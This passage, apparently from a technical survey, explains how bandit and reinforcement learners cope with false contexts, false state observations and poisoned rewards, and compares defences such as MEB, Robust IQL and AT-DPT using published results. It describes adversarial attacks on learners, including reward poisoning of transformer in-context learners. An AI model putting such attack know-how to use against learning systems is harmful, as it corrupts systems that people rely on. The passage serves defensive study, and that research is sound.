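θ̂ = (average of x̃x̃ᵀ − Σₑ)⁻¹ × (average of x̃r)

In the earlier ten-round example, the true context was 0.5 and θ was 0.6, but the displayed context x̃ alternated between 0.75 and 0.25. Ordinary regression divides the average of x̃r, 0.15, by the average of x̃², 0.3125, and estimates θ as 0.48. Subtracting the error variance, 0.0625, from the denominator gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, the true value.

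The correction fails if the learner uses the noisy context to choose an arm, because the errors in one arm's records then no longer have the covariance Σₑ. In the earlier example, the two arms are identical, with a coefficient of 0.6. If the learner picks arm A with probability 0.8 when it sees 0.75 and with probability 0.2 when it sees 0.25, most of arm A's records will contain a positive error and most of arm B's will contain a negative one.

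Guo and colleagues repair this by reweighting. They divide each record by the probability with which the learner chose that arm given the displayed context. In the example, arm A's rare records with a context of 0.25 get four times the weight of its common ones with 0.75. The reweighted records look as if the learner had chosen arms without looking at the context, and subtracting the error covariance works again. The expected results are as follows:

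| Estimate | Arm A (truth: 0.6) | Arm B (truth: 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Standard correction | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Reweighted correction | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The standard correction does more harm than good here. It makes arm B look more than twice as good as arm A, although the arms are the same. If the learner always picked B when it saw 0.25, the standard correction for B would require dividing by zero.

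Reweighting works only if every arm has some chance of being chosen in every context. The algorithm, called MEB, therefore picks the arm that looks worse with probability p = t^(−1/3) in round t. A higher probability would waste more rounds, and a lower one would make the estimate less accurate. The error after t rounds is about 1/√(pt), so with this choice of p, the error and the regret from exploring in round t are both about t^(−1/3). Summed over T rounds with d features, the regret is about dT^(2/3), or 100,000 for a million rounds and ten features.

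Guo and colleagues also prove a faster rate, d√T or about 10,000, against a less demanding benchmark that must also explore with a fixed probability. Health studies often require such exploration so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards. Exploring still reduces the learner's reward, but it reduces the benchmark's reward too.

Both rates depend on the strong assumption that, in every round, the error changes the predicted difference between the two arms by at most a fraction ρ < 1 of the true difference. A learner that knew θ would then always choose correctly from the noisy context, so the assumption removes the loss that no estimator could prevent. It rules out swapped labels, for example, because a swap changes the predicted difference between the sport and finance articles from +0.5 to −0.5, a change of twice the true difference. The bounds also grow as 1/(1 − ρ), so they become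 ten times as large if errors may cancel 90% of the difference.

The errors in simulations did not satisfy this limit, but MEB still reduced regret considerably when rewards had little noise. With five features, 50,000 rounds, a context-error variance of 1 and a reward-noise variance of 0.1, its average regret per round was 0.205, compared with 0.721 for LinUCB and 0.392 for the standard correction.

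MEB did less well in a simulation based on HeartSteps, a study of an app that encourages physical activity. At the level of reward noise found in the real study, LinUCB had lower regret than MEB at two of the three context-error levels, and the standard correction did best at the third. Removing the bias from an estimate makes it more variable, and with only 2,500 noisy rounds the added variability can outweigh the benefit.

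The learner also needs an estimate of Σₑ. Guo and colleagues suggest estimating it from earlier studies and show that a good estimate adds little regret. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a similar reweighted estimator to draw statistical conclusions from data with noisy contexts, and notes that the error variance often has to come from auxiliary data. Neither method defends against an attacker, who can choose errors that don't average to zero or whose covariance changes.

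A learner can also try to improve the context before choosing an action. *Partially Observable Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2024) estimates a hidden context from incomplete observations and gives that estimate to the bandit algorithm. Under its assumptions, regret grows with T at the same rate as it would if the learner saw the full context. One assumption is that the variation in the estimated contexts adequately covers the variation in the true ones, and an attacker who controls the observations could violate it.

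### When the true context arrives after the choice

Sometimes the learner finds out the true context only after it has acted. For instance, a cloud provider allocates servers according to a forecast of demand and learns the actual demand afterwards. Yang and Ren (2021) study this case in *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*. The learner stores the true context with the true reward, so the regression contains no corrupted records, and errors or attacks affect only the current choice.

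Yang and Ren assume that the true context lies within a distance Δ of the displayed one. The learner considers every context in that region and prepares for the worst, but "worst" has two meanings. It can choose the arm with the highest guaranteed reward, or the arm that limits its regret. With true contexts these goals lead to the same choice, but with uncertain ones they can conflict. Suppose a visitor may or may not be a sport fan:

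| Article | Clicks if a fan | Clicks if not a fan | Lowest click rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General news | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Sport | 90% | 35% | 35% | 0.05 |

A site that wants the highest guaranteed click rate shows general news. A site that wants to limit its regret shows sport, because sport falls at most five percentage points short of the best choice, while general news could fall fifty points short. Yang and Ren recommend the first rule where a very low reward would be dangerous, and the second where the main concern is missing a much better option.

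Their algorithms, MaxMinUCB and MinWD, follow these two rules with upper confidence bounds in place of the unknown rewards. As the learner gathers data, each algorithm's performance approaches that of its rule applied with perfect knowledge of the reward function. But even with that knowledge, the rule can lose reward. In the table, the site may lose 0.05 clicks per round under the second rule, or up to 50,000 in a million rounds, however well it has learned the click rates.

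MinWD's guarantee is also weak when there are many features, because it includes a term of order T^(1 − 1/(2d)). With ten features and a million rounds, this term is about 500,000. In a simulation of choosing between data centres, each algorithm did best by its own criterion, and MinWD also performed well on actual regret.

Preparing for the worst in every round can be a mistake if attacks are rare. In the example with two visitor types, showing either article could lose 0.5 clicks in the worst case, so a site that considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer one. If it chose at random, it would lose 0.25 clicks per round on average, compared with 0.05 if it trusted a label that is wrong 10% of the time.

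If the total error is limited, seeing the true contexts later helps the learner a lot. Guo and colleagues cite another result by Yang and Ren for this setting, in which Thompson sampling has regret of about d√T + √d·C, where C is the summed length of the errors. In the running example, the second term is 316, compared with 1,100 for the derivation above. A site that verifies profiles later, for instance by checking a customer's details at payment, could use this.

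### Sellers who describe their own products

A limited corruption budget is unrealistic when the arms are sellers who write their own descriptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that LinUCB and RobustBandit have regret proportional to T in this setting, as does a learner that knows θ and picks the arm with the best description. If every seller exaggerates to win the current round, all products look about equally good, so the descriptions no longer help the learner choose.

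Their remedy permanently excludes sellers whose products disappoint by more than chance can explain. It keeps regret to at most about dK²√(KT) whenever the K sellers' strategies are in equilibrium, meaning that no seller can gain by changing its strategy alone. This bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but can be very large. With ten features, 20 sellers and a million rounds, it is about 18 million, and it becomes informative only after roughly 320 million rounds, when it falls below the number of rounds. If the sellers are truthful, the bound for a million rounds is about 45,000.

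In *COBRA*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2025) try to improve the test by comparing sellers with one another. To check one seller, the algorithm fits its model to the records of all the others, so the seller can't influence the standard it is judged by. It then makes a deliberately low estimate of the reward that the seller's descriptions imply and a deliberately high estimate of the reward that its products have earned. If the first estimate still exceeds the second, the algorithm excludes the seller.

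This requires the same θ for all sellers, and the other sellers' products must cover the features that the suspect seller claims. If only one seller offers waterproof watches, the other sellers' records contain no information about what "waterproof" is worth. When sellers over-report, and under a further condition that makes the comparison valid, regret is about d√T times a factor for poor coverage, plus √(NT) for N sellers. With ten features, 20 sellers and a million rounds, regret is about 14,000 if the coverage factor is 1 and 104,000 if it is 10. In the worst case the factor grows as √T, which makes the first term linear in T and leaves no useful guarantee.

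The visitors themselves may also misreport. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) considers users who falsify private information to get a better result in a single round, as a patient in a clinical trial might. Its mechanism, based on Thompson sampling, removes their incentive to lie, and regret then grows only as log T in the setting the paper analyses. Like the rules for sellers, the mechanism relies on the self-interest of the people who supply the contexts, so it would not stop someone who only wants to make the site perform badly.

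### Defences for neural learners

Recent defences against deliberate corruption mostly assume that contexts are true. Di and Gu, for example, extend a guarantee with a dC term to problems in which an adversary may also choose new underlying rewards in each round, but the corruption still affects only rewards. Defences for neural bandits, which replace the linear model with a neural network, also assume that only rewards are corrupted. *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions* (Qi, Ban and colleagues, 2024) presents one such defence, R-NeuralUCB. Like CW-OFUL, it gives less weight to uncertain records, but it also trains a separate version of the network for each available arm. If the learner is uncertain about an arm, that arm's version stays closer to its starting point and relies less on records that may be false.

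A learner can treat a false context as a false reward, which suggests that methods for handling corrupted rewards should also help against context attacks. If the true reward function is h and the learner sees x̃ instead of the true context x, the reward appears to be corrupted by h(x) − h(x̃). The steeper h is, the larger this corruption can be. If changing the context by a distance of 0.01 can change the expected reward by 0.5, an attacker with a small context budget can produce a large apparent reward corruption.

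Telikani and Gandomi tested R-NeuralUCB and RobustBandit against their context attack, along with three learners that have no special defence. On Yelp data, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Learner | Designed to resist | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | nothing | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | nothing | 76.6% |
| Neural Thompson sampling | nothing | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | false rewards and contexts | 58.2% |
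| R-NeuralUCB | false rewards | 53.4% |

The learner designed only for false rewards resisted slightly better than the one whose theory covers false contexts. Both did better than the undefended learners, but more than half of the attacks on each still succeeded. The attack also adapted to these two learners by putting more emphasis on making the false contexts look statistically normal.

Even perfect estimates would not have reduced the attack's success rate to zero, because the learner still has to choose from the contexts it is shown in the current round. Downweighting a suspicious record only limits its effect on later rounds.

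## What changes when actions affect later states?

In a contextual bandit, the article a site shows one visitor has no effect on who visits next. Reinforcement learning deals with problems in which actions do affect what happens next. For example, if a robot leans too far forward, it will be falling a moment later. The context becomes a state, such as the angle and speed of every joint, and each new state depends on the previous state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

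To act well, the learner has to look beyond the immediate reward. It estimates the value V(s) of each state s, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and 0.99 is a common choice. For each step, the learner stores the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then fits its estimate for taking action a in state s to the target

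r + γV(s′)

With γ = 0, the target is the reward alone, as in a bandit.

### How far one false record spreads

A false reward directly changes one target, and the error spreads to other targets that depend on it. Suppose a robot always passes through the same sequence of states, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and an attacker raises the reward at the last step by 1. The value of the last state rises by 1, that of the state before it by 0.99, and that of the state a hundred steps before the last by 0.37. If the attacker adds c to every reward in an endless run, every value rises by c/(1 − γ), or 100c.

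Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* that the next state in one record is also the starting state in the following one. One wrong sensor reading of a state therefore corrupts both the outcome of one step and the input to the next.

A false next state can distort the learning target far more than a false reward can. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100. A false reward within the valid range moves the target by at most 1, while a false next state can move it by up to 99, by making a safe position look like a fall or the reverse. That is the worst case, and a small error in a joint angle usually gives a state of similar value. A false current state has the same effect as a false context in a bandit, because the learner credits the target to a situation that never occurred.

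### After training, only false observations matter

The earlier sections mostly assumed a learner that keeps updating. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a policy and then deploy it without further learning. False state observations and false rewards can both do harm during training, but after that only false observations can, as with a bandit that has stopped updating.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state s. The attacker shows the agent a state from a permitted set B(s), the agent chooses an action based on what it is shown, and the environment transitions from s. Finding the most harmful attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary planning problem. Finding the best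 policy is much harder, as the paper's three-state example shows.

In each state the agent can stay or move on, and moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Without an attack, the best policy is to leave state 1 and then stay, which has a value of 100 from any starting state when γ = 0.99. Now suppose the attacker can display any state to the agent. The table gives the value of several policies under the worst attack.

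| Policy | Start in 1 | Start in 2 | Start in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The policy that was best without an attack now earns nothing, because the attacker displays state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is anywhere else. The other four policies ignore the display, so the attacker cannot affect them. For an agent that starts in state 1 and has no memory, randomising earns more than any deterministic policy. In an ordinary decision process without an attacker, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

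No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay whatever the display shows, but then it earns nothing from state 1.

Memory helps if the agent knows where it began. From state 1, it can earn the full 100 under any attack by moving once and then staying forever, but it has to remember that it has already moved. If it does not know where it began, memory is not enough. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) revisits this example and proves that even with memory, no policy is best from every start. At the first step, the attacker can make all three starts look the same, yet the agent should move from state 1 and stay in the other two. If all three starts are equally likely, the agent does best by staying, which earns about 67 on average.

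### What memory is worth

Kaplowitz and colleagues also computed the value of memory over the first twelve decisions of the Atari game Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. At first the attack had no effect, because the game always began the same way and the agent could follow a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen. They then added a second possible start, whose screen was similar enough to the first for the attacker to make the agent confuse the two. The attacker could change the screen by a total amount that, if spread evenly, came to under three grey levels per pixel.

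The agent's value was 0.857 without an attack, about 0.759 under attack when neither side used memory, and 0.817 under attack when both did. Memory therefore recovered about three-fifths of the loss. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the agent noticing manipulation from the sequence of screens.

But the attacker can use memory too. In a small game from the same paper, the agent makes one choice, lands in a random state, receives a report of that state, which may be false, and chooses again. The game is worth 0.25 to the agent if neither side has memory and 0 if both do, because the attacker can base its false report on the agent's first choice. Solving time also grows quickly with the number of steps, and adding two steps to randomly generated games multiplied it by 20 to 30.

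A cheaper defence is to train the policy so that similar states lead to similar actions. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound on what an attacker can take away from a policy:

loss ≤ 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R × D

Here R is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest change in the action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, that a permitted false display can cause. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about half a percentage point. The bound gives a reason to use a smooth policy, but it rarely guarantees much.

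The method did better than that in practice. In the game Pong, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that no permitted change to the screen altered the agent's action in any frame, but for most tasks they could not certify a reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses a different defence by training an attacker and the agent in turn, each against the current version of the other.

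How much this matters depends on which false states the attacker can display. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), the same action is usually best in both the true state and the false one. If the attacker can display only false states for which this holds, the ordinary best policy loses nothing. I find this assumption plausible for slightly altered camera images. It fails for the three-state example, and it would fail for a news site whose attacker swaps the labels "sport" and "finance" in order to change the best choice.

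### States, actions, rewards and next states in one benchmark

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of corruption comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of records and can't collect more. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) falsified one element at a time in 30% of the records. The tasks were HalfCheetah and Hopper, the simulated running and hopping robots described earlier, and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. They tested each trained policy in an uncorrupted simulator, using a scale on which random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

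Six of the learners estimate values from rewards. One of them, implicit Q-learning (IQL), imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. Another, Robust IQL, is a version of IQL that Yang and colleagues designed to resist corruption. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three tasks.

| False element | Random: six learners | Random: IQL | Random: Robust IQL | Adversarial: six learners | Adversarial: IQL | Adversarial: Robust IQL |
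|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 17 | 34 | 39 | 27 | 34 | 52 |
| Next state | 20 | 19 | 58 | 13 | 9 | 54 |
| Reward | 44 | 59 | 71 | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| Action | 61 | 63 | 73 | 32 | 31 | 54 |

On average, false states and false next states did much more harm than false rewards, whether the corruption was random or adversarial. But under adversarial corruption, a learner called CQL scored lower with false rewards (38) than with false states (48).

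The changes to states and rewards were not comparable in size. In the random test, Yang and colleagues shifted each feature of a state by up to one standard deviation, but replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. They had multiplied the reward range by 30 because they found that offline learners tolerate small reward noise. This made the test more likely to show harm from false rewards, yet false states still did more damage, so I find the random result fairly convincing.

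The adversarial result is weaker evidence because this time the comparison favored the state attack. That attack searched for the change within one standard deviation that most reduced the value assigned by a separately trained model, while the reward attack only reversed the reward's sign. A reward attack that also searched for the worst change might have done more harm.

A seventh learner, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded actions without using rewards or next states, so corrupting either left its scores unchanged. But because it copies bad actions along with good ones, it averaged only 24 in the random test, compared with 44 for IQL and 60 for Robust IQL.

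### Why false next states are easier to repair than false states

Yang and colleagues traced the damage from false next states to the targets r + γV(s′). False next states produced many extreme targets, while false rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets, even at the enlarged scale. This fits the calculation above, in which a false next state could move a target 99 times as far as a false reward within the valid range.

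Ordinary IQL makes the problem worse because it keeps two estimates of each value and uses the lower one. This repeatedly lowers the values when targets are extreme, though it is normally a sensible precaution because corrupted records tend to have uncertain values. Robust IQL trains several estimates and uses a less extreme quantile of them, replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, and rescales the state features. Together these changes raised the average score from 19 to 58 when next states were randomly corrupted, but only from 34 to 39 when states were.

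This difference fits the earlier regression examples. A next state helps determine the outcome the learner tries to predict, so a false one produces a large residual, which Huber's penalty can cap. The starting state is the input, and capping residuals does little to correct a false input. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of corrupted records, they also found that false states were the hardest case for their method.

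Their theory does not predict this. They prove that corruption lowers IQL's performance by at most an amount proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of records and ζ is the total corruption. Errors in rewards and next states count towards ζ in full, but the distortion from false states and actions counts only through its logarithm. The proof assumes that the learner already has the correct value function, and false states are among the things that stop it from learning one, so the theorem does not show that false states are the milder problem.

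### Can the learner repair stored states?

Later work has found the same difference between rewards and states. Xu and colleagues train a model to predict the actions and rewards in a sequence of records. If the prediction error for an action or reward is far above the usual level, their method treats the recorded value as corrupted and replaces it with the prediction. They leave the repair of states to future work. A state has many features, whereas a reward is one number, and replacing a state with a poor prediction could do more harm than good.

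They found that the type of learner matters. The Decision Transformer, which treats the records as a sequence and learns to predict the next action, held up better against false states than learners that estimate values, especially when only a tenth of the data was available. Their improved version scored 29% higher overall.

Deleting the false records may not be enough. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, removed exactly the corrupted records, which no real learner could do. The learners still did not fully recover, particularly with small datasets, and those that rely on whole sequences broke down because the sequences now had gaps. When actions affect later states, deleting a false record loses one observation, as it does in a bandit, and also breaks the link between the steps before and after it.

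*ADG* therefore tries to restore the states. It trains a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise, on short stretches of the recorded sequence. This model estimates which states contain noise. A second model then learns from the records that look clean and repairs the rest. With random noise, this brought most learners close to their scores on clean data. Neighbouring states make the repair possible because a robot's position at one moment limits where it can be at the next. The method should work less well against an attacker who falsifies a whole stretch consistently, as in the illusory attacks described earlier.

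None of this shows how much harm equal amounts of corruption would do. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) also makes its reward corruption harsher, for the same reason as Yang and colleagues. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) keeps the 30% corruption rate. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) continues the corruption after the offline phase, while the agent learns from new experience.

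### Learners that adapt without further training

Some recent agents, called in-context learners, keep adapting to rewards after training, so false rewards can mislead them during deployment as well. They are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, and they receive the history of their own states, actions and rewards as input. (Here "context" means this history, not the feature vector of a contextual bandit.) Their parameters stay fixed after training, but their behaviour changes because they use the history to identify which actions lead to high rewards.

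*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies this with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from many example tasks to predict the best action. In the main experiment, each task was a bandit with five arms, no contexts and 500 rounds. The arms' average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. In a random 40% of rounds, the attacker added a fixed amount to each arm's reward. It incurred a penalty if the vector of these five amounts was longer than 3.

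The defence, AT-DPT, trains the transformer further while 200 attackers, one per task, learn to reduce its true reward. The table gives total regret over 500 rounds. In the third column, each learner faces attackers trained against that type of learner.

| Learner | No attack | Trained attacker | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13 | 24 | 39 |
| DPT | 12 | 59 | 37 |
| Thompson sampling | 9 | 94 | 34 |
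| Robust Thompson sampling | 10 | 93 | 34 |
| UCB | 16 | 88 | 38 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 16 | 83 | 32 |

The budget is large enough to defeat any learner that relies on plain averages. If the attacker lowers the best arm's reward by 3 in 40% of rounds, its average falls by 1.2, which is more than any possible gap between two arms. But the false rewards are ten standard deviations below the true ones, and 60% of the rewards are still uncorrupted. A learner that has seen many such tasks can recognise the implausible rewards and discount them, which is similar to the paper's own explanation.

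This protection is specific to the kind of attack that AT-DPT saw in training. Under the random attack, AT-DPT had more regret than under the attack it was trained on, and more than the trimmed version of UCB. It also failed against a transformer attacker that adapted to the learner's behaviour, with regret rising from 23 to 88. Training against such attackers reduced this to 37, but regret without an attack then rose from about 14 to 21, though with a wide margin of error.

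In linear bandits with two features and ten arms, the advantage was larger. Under attack, AT-DPT had a regret of about 2.5, compared with 35 for both LinUCB and a tuned version of Ding and colleagues' widened LinUCB, and 71 for the original DPT. Without an attack, all four had regrets between 2.9 and 3.9. An in-context learner without special training can therefore be more fragile than the standard algorithm it replaces.

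The results also held in problems where actions affect later states. In one, the agent searches a five-by-five grid for two hidden goals, one worth 1 per step and the other 2. The attack cut DPT's average reward per episode from 307 to 144, while AT-DPT's fell only from 267 to 242. Without an attack, AT-DPT therefore earned about 13% less than DPT. AT-DPT's score also fell only slightly under attack in a navigation task with camera images, from 113 to 105.

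All of this requires clean environments and training tasks whose best actions are known. When the researchers replaced a random 30% of the best actions in the bandit experiment with the second-best, regret rose from 13 to 26 without an attack and from 24 to 41 under attack.

In the experiments, the attacker falsified only rewards. An in-context learner also reads the past states in its history and the current state before each action. An attacker who falsified these states could distort what the learner infers about the task and also misdirect its next action, as a context attacker can in a bandit.
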